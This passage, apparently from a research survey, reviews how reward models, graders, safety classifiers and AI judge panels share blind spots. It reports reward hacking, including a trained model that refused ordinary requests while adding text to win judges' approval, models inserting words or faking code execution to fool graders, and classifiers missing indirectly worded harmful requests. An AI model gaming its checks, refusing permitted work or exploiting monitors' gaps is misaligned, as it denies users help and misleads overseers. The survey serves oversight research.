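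Christian and colleagues then trained their own pairs with identical data and settings. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. Closing most of it took roughly 100,000 comparisons. Another developer's pair still had a large gap after more than 630,000, though its training method is designed to preserve more of the base model.

Christian and colleagues' experiment shows how two reward models could inherit the same error. It does not show that they would accept the same faulty replies, because neither "Freedom" nor "Love" is a mistake and the researchers did not optimise a generator against these models. The risk of a shared error is greater if developers choose from a narrow range of base models. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) reports that the leaderboard of RewardBench, a public benchmark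 for reward models, leans towards a single model family.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence of shared misses. The researchers used the open model gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge and trained smaller judges to reproduce its scores. Some of the small judges learned to give a score immediately, while others first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning. When chat models were trained against the judges that scored immediately, the familiar pattern appeared, in which the small judge's scores rose and the gold judge's eventually fell. Chat models trained against the reasoning judges earned high scores from both.

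The high scores were undeserved. Liu and colleagues read more than 100 replies from one of these chat models, based on Llama 3.1, and found that it consistently refused ordinary requests and added text that led judges to approve the refusal. They then tested the model on Arena-Hard, a benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares replies with those of a baseline model. GPT-4.1 had played no part in the training, but it preferred this model's creative writing to the baseline's about 90% of the time.

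Here a second checker missed faults in optimised outputs that a human reader could easily see. The overlap had limits, since the model scored only 39% on Arena-Hard's harder prompts, and two other chat models trained the same way did worse on the benchmark. The two judges, GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b, may also share weaknesses because OpenAI built both.

Imitating the gold judge's reasoning seems to have mattered. When the small judges learned without doing so, the gold judge no longer gave high scores to the chat models trained against them. For the smaller of the two judges tested, agreement with the gold judge on ordinary replies had barely changed (85.1 compared with 85.9, where 100 is perfect). One explanation is that the small judges had copied the gold judge's blind spots along with its reasoning. Another is that reasoning judges resist simple tricks, so a chat model trained against them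 learns only tricks that work on many judges.

### Benchmark scores and results after training

Benchmarks test reward models on fixed sets of replies, which may rarely trigger the errors that optimisation finds. *RewardBench 2* (2025) tested whether its own scores predicted the results of reinforcement learning. Low scores roughly predicted poor results, but reward models with scores between 49.8 and 68.5 produced similarly good generators.

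The choice of base model had a stronger effect. Results fell sharply when the reward model and the generator were built on different base models, and in those cases some of the highest-scoring reward models failed to improve the generator. Results were also worse when the two were trained on different kinds of prompts. A reward model related to the generator may therefore train it better, but the two may also share weaknesses, and a release gate from the same family could share them too.

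*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) similarly found that a higher RewardBench score did not reliably lead to better Arena-Hard results. The reward model's susceptibility to exploitation mattered more. Training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to make replies longer, while a 72-billion-parameter one kept their length much more stable. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, a large judge that gave scores without reasoning agreed with the gold judge slightly more often than a small reasoning judge (87.8 compared with 85.9). But the gold judge's scores later fell only for the chat models trained against the large judge.

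Accuracy still predicts large differences in the results of training. In one study covered by Gupta and Joshi, judges that were at most 81% accurate made the generator worse, and judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. In another, replacing a mathematics grader with a far more accurate one added only 0.8 points after training. Benchmarks can identify poor reward models but are much less useful for choosing among good ones. Benchmark scores also don't measure whether two reward models would overrate the same outputs.

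### Random noise and repeatable errors

When a task has a known answer, developers can replace the reward model with a grader that compares each answer with the correct one or runs tests. This method, *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, still depends on the grader's verdicts, and a grader that consistently accepts the same kind of wrong answer can do more harm than one that accepts wrong answers at random.

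Suppose a grader accepts every correct answer and 10% of wrong ones. If it picks that 10% at random, each kind of wrong answer earns a reward a tenth of the time, so correct answers still earn more. If it instead accepts the wrong answers that contain a certain phrase, a wrong answer with the phrase earns as much as a correct one. The grader accepts 10% of wrong answers at the start in both cases, but in the second that share can rise to 100% as the generator learns to use the phrase.

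*Rate or Fate?* (2026) studied purely random noise by training a model to write Python and flipping some of the verdicts of an accurate grader. In theory, the strength of the learning signal is proportional to:

J = 1 − P(accept, given wrong) − P(reject, given correct)

A model can learn as long as J is positive. Gupta and Joshi report a success rate of 20.8% without noise. When noise reduced J to 0.3, the rate was 16.0% if most errors were false rejections and 14.6% if most were false accepts. In another study they cover, a model reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark when rewards were flipped on 40% of the training questions, compared with 75.9% without flips.

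*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared random grading errors with repeatable ones on arithmetic problems. Random errors and repeatable false rejections mostly delayed learning, but repeatable false accepts could do lasting damage. When the grader accepted any answer containing "Certainly", the model added the word to mostly correct working, and its accuracy stopped improving at 64.3%. The "python" error described earlier was much worse because, along with the word, the model learned to write code, pretend to have run it and give an arbitrary result.

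The initial error rate did not predict the damage to accuracy. When the grader accepted wrong answers within an equal distance on either side of the right one, accuracy levelled off. A lopsided range produced fewer false accepts but caused accuracy to collapse. Egashira and colleagues knew every correct answer, so they could measure these effects exactly. They did not test whether another imperfect grader would have accepted the same answers.

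Some repeatable errors are hard for a generator to exploit, which may be why training on the loose tests in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* did not make wrongly rewarded programs more common. In the largest group of these errors, all 55 wrong programs were different, so the model had no single trick to learn. Sampling 16 programs per task before training predicted fairly well which tasks would reward wrong code.

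The stricter tests in that study served as a second checker, and on 313 of 378 tasks they shared no tests with the loose set. But the study counted a false accept only when the stricter tests rejected a program, so it could not detect a fault that both sets missed.

AI graders are usually easier to exploit than fixed rules. On one set of mathematics problems in Gupta and Joshi's survey, a rule-based grader rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while an AI grader accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found AI graders more accurate than rule-based ones on fixed sets of answers but more vulnerable to exploitation once training began. AI graders can also miss a larger share of wrong answers as the generator improves. One AI grader without access to the correct answers caught 68% of a weak generator's wrong answers and 17% of a strong generator's.

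Optimisation can exploit errors that are not shared. In another study from the survey, training against a yes-or-no AI judge collapsed in five of ten runs, mostly because the model learned to submit empty answers, which almost any second check would reject. Further training on the judge's known weaknesses reduced the average number of false accepts from 655 to 42, but a new search found other inputs that fooled it 9% to 31% of the time.

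### Different judges with the same rubric

For open-ended questions, a grader may use a *rubric*, a list of criteria written for each prompt. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical and science questions with either GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge or gpt-oss-120b as a stronger one. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then graded the replies with the same rubrics. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a similar check, regrading replies every 20 training steps with a stronger judge from another model family.

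Mahmoud and colleagues measured how often all three panel members rejected criteria that the training judge had begun to mark as met. With the weak judge on medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The panel therefore caught many of the errors that the weak judge missed. The share of errors the panel missed is unknown, because the criteria that both the judge and the panel accepted include real improvements as well as shared mistakes.

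The weak judge wrongly credited about seven times as many criteria as the stronger one, but both made similar kinds of mistake: they accepted replies that met only part of a criterion, implied a required point without stating it, or merely touched on the right topic. Mahmoud and colleagues see this as a general weakness of rubric grading. But the two judges may still have been wrong about different replies.

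Changing the instructions revealed more than changing the judge. With the rubric, the panel of three AI models preferred the replies of the model trained against the stronger judge on 85.8% of medical prompts. Without it, the panel preferred the untrained model's replies on 78.4%, and rated the trained model's replies as more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and very little penalised false or unnecessary statements.

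The verdicts made without a rubric also came from AI models, and could partly reflect a bias against long replies. But if those verdicts are right, a release gate using the same rubrics would have approved most of the worse replies, even with a judge from a different company.

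## Content classifiers built from shared data

Like judges that use the same rubric, a content classifier and the chat model it checks can share a weakness. The classifier learns from a written list of harms, and developers can use the same list, or the same labelled examples, to teach the chat model what to refuse.

### From a list of harms to a verdict

To build a content classifier, or *guard model*, developers start from a *taxonomy*, a list of harm categories with definitions. They collect requests and replies, have people or an AI model label each one safe or unsafe, and fine-tune a language model to predict the labels. The finished classifier gives each new text a score, such as the probability that it is unsafe, and flags texts that score above a threshold.

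A lower threshold catches more harm but raises more false alarms. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, ran the WildGuard classifier on 344 harmful requests that Google's chat model Gemma 4 answered. WildGuard missed 298 of them with a threshold that flagged 0.1% of harmless requests, 177 at 1%, and 39 at 10%. Developers who ask a general chat model for a verdict get whatever balance that model has. *Safety-Flag* (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 85% of harmless texts and missed 8% of harmful ones, while OLMo-2-7B raised few false alarms but had the highest miss rate of the models tested.

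A classifier can read the user's request before the chat model sees it, the reply before the user sees it, or both. Most chat models have also learned to refuse harmful requests. This training acts as an earlier check, so a harmful reply is an error that the training failed to prevent.

### Shared categories, data and base models

Suppose a taxonomy has no category for dishonest fundraising. Developers who use it to collect training requests will gather none about dishonest fundraising, so the chat model won't be trained to refuse them. Labellers who follow it will mark deceptive appeals for donations as safe, and the classifier will learn to accept them. A test set built on the same taxonomy will contain no such appeals, so neither gap will lower a test score. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) lists donation requests among the harms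 that many safety benchmarks overlook, along with leaks of personal information and misuse of a platform's own features.

Developers of content classifiers often reuse one another's data and base models. *AprielGuard* (2025) takes its 16 harm categories from an existing dataset, chosen partly because benchmarks were available. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes a classifier trained on WildGuard's training data, with extra category labels from GPT-4.1, and tested partly on WildGuard's test set. *GSPR* (2025) combines the WildGuard data with data from Aegis, BeaverTails and OR-Bench, which are also public. According to *ExpGuard* (2026), Nvidia's Aegis-Guard is a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama Guard, and *TRACE* (2026) reports that Qwen3Guard-8B and YuFeng-XGuard-8B were both built on Qwen3-8B.

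A flaw in a popular dataset can spread to the classifiers trained on it. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) audited WildGuardMix, the dataset used to train WildGuard. All 10,651 refusals among its 21,286 replies to harmful requests are labelled "unharmful". A classifier can learn from this to treat the wording of a refusal as a sign of safety, whatever else the reply contains. In tests of nine classifiers, those trained on WildGuardMix or a similar dataset relied on this shortcut most. Two trained on Aegis 2.0, whose makers added 5,200 more varied safe replies, relied on it much less. Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard also showed the shortcut, but the cause is unknown because their developers have not disclosed their training data.

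Feng and colleagues also point out that developers often take safe examples from safety-trained models and harmful examples from models without such training. A classifier may therefore learn from harmful replies that differ from the ones it must catch after release.

Karne's training experiment shows more directly that one public dataset can create a blind spot. Qwen3Guard, fine-tuned on 450 harmful requests and ordinary harmless ones, caught 42% of new harmful requests that Gemma 4 answered. When Karne added 1,350 requests from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, to the training data, the classifier caught only 4%. OR-Bench requests tend to be indirect and are all labeled "safe", so the classifier learned to discount indirect wording. With a more varied training set, adding OR-Bench did not cause this drop on the new requests, but it still lowered average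 recall on 24 unfamiliar benchmarks from 55% to 44%. Karne reports that these results also hold for Llama Guard 3.

The public datasets differ considerably, however. Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks*, found that prompts from five of them formed distinct clusters, with one collection concentrating on privacy and WildGuardMix on self-harm. *SafetyPrompts* (2024), an earlier review, counted 26 safety datasets in nine popular benchmarks, 17 of which appeared in only one benchmark. Two classifiers built from different collections may well have different gaps.

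### Agreement and unfamiliar tests

*RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) ran Llama Guard, WildGuard and Google's ShieldGemma on replies that five open chat models gave to harmful questions. The classifiers look for different harms. ShieldGemma checks for four kinds, including hate speech and sexually explicit content, while WildGuard's categories include privacy and misinformation. The study counted a reply as unsafe if at least two classifiers flagged it, so a harmful reply that two of them missed counted as safe.

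Models from the same family can reach different verdicts. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) gave Llama 4 and Llama Guard the moderation policy of the social network Bluesky. Llama Guard passed many posts that Llama 4 flagged as rude or as containing nudity.

Classifiers can score much lower on new prompts than on published ones. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared results on 1,300 published prompts and 145 that its researchers wrote. Qwen3Guard-8B's score fell from 91.0% to 33.8%, while that of IBM's Granite Guardian fell only 6.5 points. Familiarity with the published prompts could explain part of Qwen3Guard's drop, but the new prompts were also less explicit, and the two effects can't be separated in this comparison.

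Overlap between a classifier's training data and a benchmark is easy to miss without a deliberate search. *Baszta* (2026), which presents a Polish classifier, found that 899 of the 900 items in one public benchmark were in the classifier's training data, and excluded that benchmark from its results.

Classifiers can also do badly on a new test because the test defines harm differently. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) tested five classifiers on its own labels. Their F1 scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.60 as released and from 0.65 to 0.81 after fine-tuning on those labels. When a test uses a new definition of harm, many classifiers would miss the same texts even if they shared no training data.

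Classifiers' strengths also vary by subject and language. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested 19 classifiers and found that different ones did best in different domains, such as social media. In the Qwen team's own tests, Qwen3Guard beat earlier classifiers at judging replies in all ten major languages, but at judging requests in only six.

### Requests that the chat model answers

Karne measured something close to the conditional miss rate for requests. The study took 647 harmful requests from three public benchmarks and had an AI model rewrite each one at different levels of explicitness. It then ran each version through Gemma 4 eight times. The model answered 12 of the most explicit versions and 340 of the least explicit at least once. Four classifiers then scored the same requests, each with a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless requests. The table covers the least explicit versions.

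| Classifier | Missed, all requests | Missed, requests Gemma refused | Missed, requests Gemma answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 85% | 74% | 96% |
| Qwen3Guard | 60% | 45% | 74% |
| WildGuard | 46% | 37% | 53% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 41% | 37% | 45% |

Every classifier did worse on the requests that got past Gemma's refusal training. The difference was small for gpt-oss-safeguard, but on plainly worded requests it missed 61% of those Gemma answered and 22% of those Gemma refused. The gaps were narrower with a second chat model, Qwen3-32B, and gpt-oss-safeguard's gap on the least explicit requests almost disappeared.

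When Karne pooled the four classifiers, the pattern held in all eight harm categories, which suggests it isn't just a result of Gemma answering milder requests that classifiers could reasonably pass. Gemma refused 344 requests in their bluntest form but answered them in a softer one, and two automated graders agreed that 86% of these led to at least one harmful answer.

A better explanation is that both Gemma and the classifiers treat explicit wording as a sign of harm. Without changing the text, Karne altered Qwen3Guard's internal activity in the way more explicit wording normally would. Qwen3Guard then flagged 100% of the answered requests, up from 26%. A random change of the same size had no effect. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, indirect wording makes a request difficult for every checker. The models could have learned this association from training data without sharing a benchmark.

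### Harmful replies from safety-trained models

A classifier that reads the reply might still catch what a request classifier misses. Hu, Park and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Choosing Where and How to Moderate*, using 1,250 prompts that annotators wrote for the study. GPT-4 or GPT-5.1 answered each prompt with external filters switched off, and people labelled both prompts and replies. They rated 618 prompts harmful, but only 37 of those led to a harmful reply. Another nine harmful replies came from harmless prompts.

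Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety classifier missed 30 of these 46 harmful replies, or 65%. The published totals imply that it missed only 37 of the 618 harmful prompts, or 6%. This gap may not be due to overlap, because the prompts and replies also differ in length and severity. The average prompt had 19 words and the average reply 205, and the classifier's design suits short texts. Annotators gave the highest severity rating to 56% of the harmful prompts but to only seven of the 46 harmful replies, or 15%. As in the Qwen3Guard experiment, training may have left mainly borderline cases.

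*From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (Hu, Wei and Atluri, 2026), a companion study of the same prompts and replies, supports this second reading. It gave general models the harm definitions and asked them to grade each text. GPT-5 caught 92% of the harm annotators marked in prompts but 48% of the harm they marked in replies. DeepSeek V3.1, from a different company, caught 86% and 32%. Such different checkers all did much worse on replies, so the length and mildness of the replies probably explain much of the drop.

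In the companion study, the chat models gave harmful replies to 25% of harmful sexual prompts, compared with 7% to 11% in the other harm categories, and GPT-5 missed more sexual content than any other kind when grading. The generator and checker may both have a blind spot for sexual content, but a grader that misses the same share of harmful replies in every category will also miss more in a category that has more of them.

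Hu, Park and colleagues repeated their test with 5,654 public prompts, GPT-5 as the chat model and a classifier based on Google's T5. AI graders judged 75 replies harmful, and the classifier missed 35 of them. Its developers had trained it on about half of the prompts, though not on GPT-5's replies. It missed 13 of the 38 harmful replies to prompts from its training data and 22 of the 37 to prompts it had not been trained on. The numbers are small, but familiar subject matter seems to help the classifier even when the text is new.

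The 65% figure is the classifier's miss rate on harmful replies from a refusal-trained model. To tell whether the model's and classifier's blind spots overlap, a study would also need the same classifier's miss rate on harmful replies of similar length and severity from a model without refusal training. Neither of the Microsoft studies measured this, and Karne made a comparable measurement only for requests.

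### Combining classifiers

Researchers studied combinations of classifiers long before chat models existed. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) recount in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* that Kuncheva and Whitaker compared measures of diversity in 2003 and found them imperfect guides to a group's accuracy. Researchers studying attacks later warned that someone who exploits a property common to every classifier can defeat the whole group with the effort needed to defeat one.

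One option is to run the same classifier on both the request and the reply. The table shows how this worked with the Azure classifier. "Useful" means the user saw a harmless and relevant reply, which could be a well-explained refusal.

| What the classifier read | Harmful replies shown | Useful replies |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46 | 94% |
| Reply only | 30 | 86% |
| Request only | 16 | 48% |
| Both | 12 | 46% |

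If the misses at the two points had been independent, about ten harmful replies would have got past both, so the overlap was slight. In the test with GPT-5, 11 got past both, compared with about seven expected. The same classifier can evidently provide a fairly independent check when it reads a different text. But the request check blocked many prompts that the chat model would have handled safely. This would happen far less in ordinary use, where few prompts are harmful.

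Karne combined different classifiers and three monitors that read Gemma's internal activity. In 15 of 21 pairs, both members missed the same request more often than independence would predict, but the excess was modest. The largest excess was 203 joint misses out of 344, compared with 180 expected. False alarms were a bigger obstacle, because a pair that flags a request when either member does needs stricter thresholds to keep its false-alarm rate at 1%, and each member then misses more. The best such pair missed 163 requests, while the best single classifier missed 153. If the pair's misses had been independent, it would still have missed 149.

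These pairs may also look more independent than they would on all harmful requests, because Gemma had answered all 344 requests in this sample. As in the earlier two-type example, the covariance shrinks when most of the remaining errors are hard.

A check that works differently may help more. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested checks on the actions of AI agents, such as deleting a database, using 560 actions that should be blocked. Two AI judges each missed 10.5% of the actions, and both missed 5.2%, nearly five times the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. Fixed text-matching rules missed 13.4%, but the rules and one judge both missed only 1.3%, almost exactly the rate expected under independence. On an outside collection that the rules had not been written for, the rules missed 53%, and their overlap with the judges was about halfway between independence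 and complete overlap. Differences in how difficult the actions were to judge accounted for 32% to 62% of the overlap between judges, depending on the method of calculation.

None of those actions came from an attacker adapting to the checks. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards against an adaptive attacker. After allowing for measurement error, they found no pair of safeguards more strongly correlated than two runs of the same attack with no safeguard. Much of the correlation reflected how easily the chat model produced each kind of harmful reply.

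Yang also added rules for cloud computing, which reduced the number of harmful actions the rule set missed by a fifth. But every group of three judges had already caught the additional actions these rules blocked, so the combined system let through the same number of harmful actions as before.

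## Surveys of shared errors across models and judge panels

Yang measured the overlap between AI judges on one kind of task. Public leaderboards allow a much wider comparison because they record how hundreds of models answered the same questions.

### Wrong answers in common

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions from HuggingFace's leaderboard and 71 models on 14,042 questions from Stanford's Helm leaderboard. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong. On Helm, where each question has three wrong options, random choices among them would agree 33% of the time, but the models agreed 60% of the time on average. On HuggingFace, where most questions have ten options, the models agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random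 choices.

On HuggingFace, two models agreed about 7 percentage points more often if they came from the same company and about 8 points more often if they shared a base architecture. Other things being equal, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 5 points more often on HuggingFace and 13 or 14 points more often on Helm. Models from different companies sometimes made the same errors too. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 chose the same option on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues know of no announced link between them.

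Random choice is a weak baseline, however, because test writers try to make wrong options tempting, and a tempting option can attract models that have nothing else in common. If three quarters of the models that get a Helm question wrong pick one option and the rest split evenly between the other two, a randomly chosen pair of them will agree 59% of the time. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers are closer to the truth and may attract more accurate models, which could explain part of the link between accuracy and agreement.

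In their third dataset, which isn't multiple choice, twenty models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions. The differences between the models' ratings and human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65 between models, and more accurate models again had more similar errors. The researchers supplied the human ratings themselves and note that such judgements are subjective.

### How shared answers mislead a judge

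Agreement on wrong answers is not a miss rate, but it helps to determine one. Suppose an AI judge answers each question itself and accepts a model's answer if it matches its own. It then accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake:

P(accept, given wrong) = P(judge wrong, given model wrong) × P(same answer, given both wrong)

If the judge fails on half the questions that the model got wrong, and gives the same wrong answer as the model on 60% of those, it accepts 30% of the model's wrong answers. It also rejects every correct answer to a question it gets wrong itself.

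Kim and colleagues graded the leaderboard models using the most accurate model from a company or architecture as the judge. The judges overrated weaker models, especially those from the judge's own family, and underrated stronger ones.

Judges often have to decide whether an answer is correct, and Goel and colleagues tested nine judges on this task. Thirty-nine models answered 8,707 questions in free text, and each judge marked the answers without seeing the solutions. The study measured the models' accuracy and their similarity to each judge using multiple-choice versions of the questions. The judge Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, even though the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice questions (51% versus 41%).

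Across the 39 models, similarity to the judge had an average correlation of 0.84 with the judge's scores. Some of this correlation arises because accurate models resemble accurate judges. After adjustment for accuracy, it was between 0.35 and 0.65 and remained statistically significant for all nine judges. Judges therefore tended to give similar models higher scores, but these scores average over correct and wrong answers, so they don't show how often judges accept wrong ones. Goel and colleagues also caution that they have not established causation, which would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable.

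Goel and colleagues also found that larger models trained on labels from smaller ones improved more on tasks where the two had made different errors before training. The link was weaker but remained after they adjusted for the gap in accuracy. A training filter that resembles its generator may therefore improve it less.

One study tested whether errors become more alike as models improve by sorting 130 models into five groups by accuracy and comparing each model with others in its group from different developers. The more accurate models had more similar errors on both benchmarks. Harder questions raised similarity only slightly, so difficulty does not explain the trend well. Tempting wrong options might still contribute, because the similarity measure assumes that unrelated models would spread their wrong answers evenly across the options.

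### Nine judges from seven families

Kohli directly measured the overlap in errors within a panel of nine judges: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. In the main test, the judges read two sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 items, and a judge's answer counted as an error if it differed from the most common human label.

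The nine judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which makes the panel equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. When the judges were unanimous, 9% of their verdicts were wrong.

Mixing model families brought little benefit. Errors were only slightly more correlated within a family than between families, and Claude and Gemini were the most correlated pair, at 0.603. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456.

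Kohli estimated how accurate a panel of independent judges would have been by running the simulation described earlier with three bands of difficulty. The simulation drew each judge's vote at random from that judge's actual verdicts on items in the same band with the same correct label. The simulated majorities were right about 94% of the time, 22 percentage points more than the real panel.

Kohli attributes only 6.8% of this shortfall to difficulty, or 13.5% with ten bands instead of three. These shares are probably too low, because human disagreement is an imperfect guide to what is hard for a language model. Suppose a band contains two-option questions, and nine judges vote independently on each. Each judge has a 95% chance of being right on half of the questions and a 40% chance on the other half. A simulation using their average accuracy of 67.5% would predict 87% accuracy for the panel,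 but the panel would actually reach 63%. Across the band, the judges' errors would have a correlation of 0.34. A result much like Kohli's could therefore come from the kind of varying difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee described, if some questions are hard for AI models in general.

The labels are another weakness, because people could reasonably disagree about whether, for example, "A man is playing a guitar on a stage" implies "A musician is performing for a crowd." On 821 of the 1,000 items, fewer than 80% of the labellers agreed. On the 51 items that every judge got wrong, an average of 35% of labellers chose the panel's answer, so some of the shared errors are defensible readings.

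But the overlap persisted on clearer questions. On the 179 items with at least 80% agreement, the panel was worth 2.67 votes. Kohli also ran the panel on RewardBench, where the judges chose the better of two replies and each item has a fixed answer. There the panel was worth 1.99 votes, and its majority vote was less accurate (92.7%) than its best member (95.5%).

### Newer and more accurate judges

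Hossain and colleagues tested newer judges on 400 items from a later version of RewardBench. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. This implies that when one was wrong, each of the others was also wrong about 60% of the time.

Strong judges overlapped much less with weak ones. The average correlation between six leading commercial models, including these three, and five small open models was only 0.07. The published averages allow a rough comparison of two possible second checks on a leading judge.

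| Second judge | Wrong on all items | Wrong where the first judge is wrong | Disputes the first judge's correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another company's leading model | 11% | about 48% | about 6% |
| Small open model | 34% | about 43% | about 33% |

The small model catches slightly more of the leading judge's errors, even though it makes three times as many errors overall. But using it as a second check would take a lot of work, because someone would have to settle every case where it disputes a correct verdict.

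Adjusting for difficulty barely changed the correlation among the leading judges on RewardBench. However, Hossain and colleagues measured difficulty by the small models' performance, and those models' failures are a poor guide to where the leading judges fail (correlation 0.07).

Wrong labels and other mistakes in a reference check could also account for some of the overlap. If two judges err independently on 5% of items and 3% of the labels are wrong, the judges' apparent errors will have a correlation of 0.33. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly flipping up to 10% of the labels hardly changed the correlation in their panel of small open models. But those judges were wrong on more than a third of items, so a few bad labels affected the correlation far less than they would for judges that are right 92% of the time.

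### A test result in place of one vote

A different kind of evidence might help a panel more than another judge would. Shu (2026), in *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, had seven AI judges read 3,241 programs by other models and decide whether each was correct. Shu then replaced one randomly chosen judge with a vote based on running the first fifth of each problem's tests. The panel's accuracy rose from 82.4% to 84.3%, even though it was worth 2.61 votes before the change and 2.57 afterward, a difference that could easily be chance.

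Replacing one of the panel's seven votes raised accuracy by 1.8 percentage points across all the programs. All of the gain came from the 16.2% of programs on which the panel had split four to three, where accuracy rose by 11.2 points. Changing one vote cannot reverse a majority of five to two or larger.

The two results are compatible because the number of effective votes depends only on how much errors overlap. The test vote's errors were about as correlated with the judges' errors (0.31) as the judges' errors were with one another (0.28), so adding it hardly changed the number. But the test vote was right 87.6% of the time, while the judges averaged 74%. Equally accurate artificial votes with randomly placed errors, which Shu also tried, raised accuracy on the close decisions by 14.6 points. The real test vote seems to have helped because it was accurate, and it would have helped more if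 its errors had been independent.

This vote was not an independent reference check, because Shu defined a correct program as one that passed the full set of tests, and the vote used part of that set. Its only possible mistake was therefore to accept a faulty program. On close decisions, the panel mostly made the opposite mistake, rejecting 34% of the correct programs.

That difference matters for a release gate, whose main purpose is to stop faulty outputs. Shu's published rates imply that about 111 of the 525 programs in close decisions were faulty. The panel accepted about 59 of these, and the test vote alone would have accepted about 96. On average, replacing a judge saved about 80 correct programs from rejection but let through about 21 more faulty ones, which raised both accuracy and the miss rate.

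The original panel accepted about 42% of the faulty programs. In nearly four fifths of those cases, the majority was too large for any single vote to overturn. The panel was also less accurate than its best judge, which was right 87.2% of the time, and no version with a replaced vote did better than that judge.

### A model's own mistakes

The simplest second check is to have the generator review its own answer. Tsui (2025, *Self-Correction Bench*) tested whether models fail to correct themselves because they lack the knowledge or because they don't use it. Tsui inserted a mistake, such as the claim that 1 + 1 is 3, into either the user's message or the model's own reply, changing nothing else.

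Fourteen open models without extended reasoning recovered from a mistake far less often when it was in their own reply than when the user made it. The average relative drop was 64.5%. At that rate, a model that reaches the right answer 60% of the time when the user makes the mistake would reach it only 21% of the time when the same mistake is in its own reply.

Tsui inserted the mistakes behind the 64.5% figure, so it doesn't measure how often models fail to correct errors they made themselves. When models were shown their own real mistakes as someone else's, they corrected them in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases. They may have lacked the knowledge to correct the rest. A fresh session therefore removes one obstacle to self-checking but leaves most errors uncorrected, at least for these models and questions.

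That one obstacle is fairly easy to remove. Adding the word "Wait" after an inserted mistake reduced the gap by 89.3%, and reasoning models had little or none. Explicit instructions may also help, since the models Blain and Noiseux tested recognized most of their own vulnerable programs when asked to look for flaws.

### Errors by stronger generators

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models answer problems in mathematics, general knowledge and language reasoning. Each model then checked its own answers and the others' without seeing the solutions. As mentioned earlier in connection with AI graders, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of Llama-3.1-8B's wrong answers in mathematics but only 17% of Qwen3-32B's.

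Zhou and colleagues found that stronger generators' errors were harder to catch even when all the generators had failed on the same problems. To rule out the possibility that stronger models simply fail on harder problems, they kept only problems that every generator had answered wrongly at least once, and compared one wrong answer from each. The result held in all three subjects and for nearly every checker. The paper's examples suggest that this is because a strong model that overlooks a case early on may reason consistently from there, so its solution looks sound, while a weak model often contradicts itself.

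The pattern held for nearly every checker, so a special match between one generator and one checker cannot be the main cause. This favors Rajput and colleagues' second explanation, that some errors are subtle enough for an unrelated checker to miss. If so, a gate could miss most of a strong generator's remaining errors even if it had nothing in common with the training filter.

By the Odds Law, acceptance by Qwen2.5-72B multiplies the odds that an answer is right by at most 3.1 when Llama-3.1-8B generated it and by at most 1.2 when Qwen3-32B did. With a strong generator, GPT-4o, a more capable checker, improved the accepted answers only slightly more than a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters did.

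### Repeated errors that differ between models

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, found much less overlap between models in one kind of error. They asked models free-form questions about trivia and science. Whenever a model's answer was wrong, they sampled 15 more answers from it, and they called the error *self-consistent* if all 15 meant the same as the first. Other errors became much rarer as models grew larger, but self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. They are also hard to detect by looking for uncertainty, because the model's answers do not vary.

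Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error.

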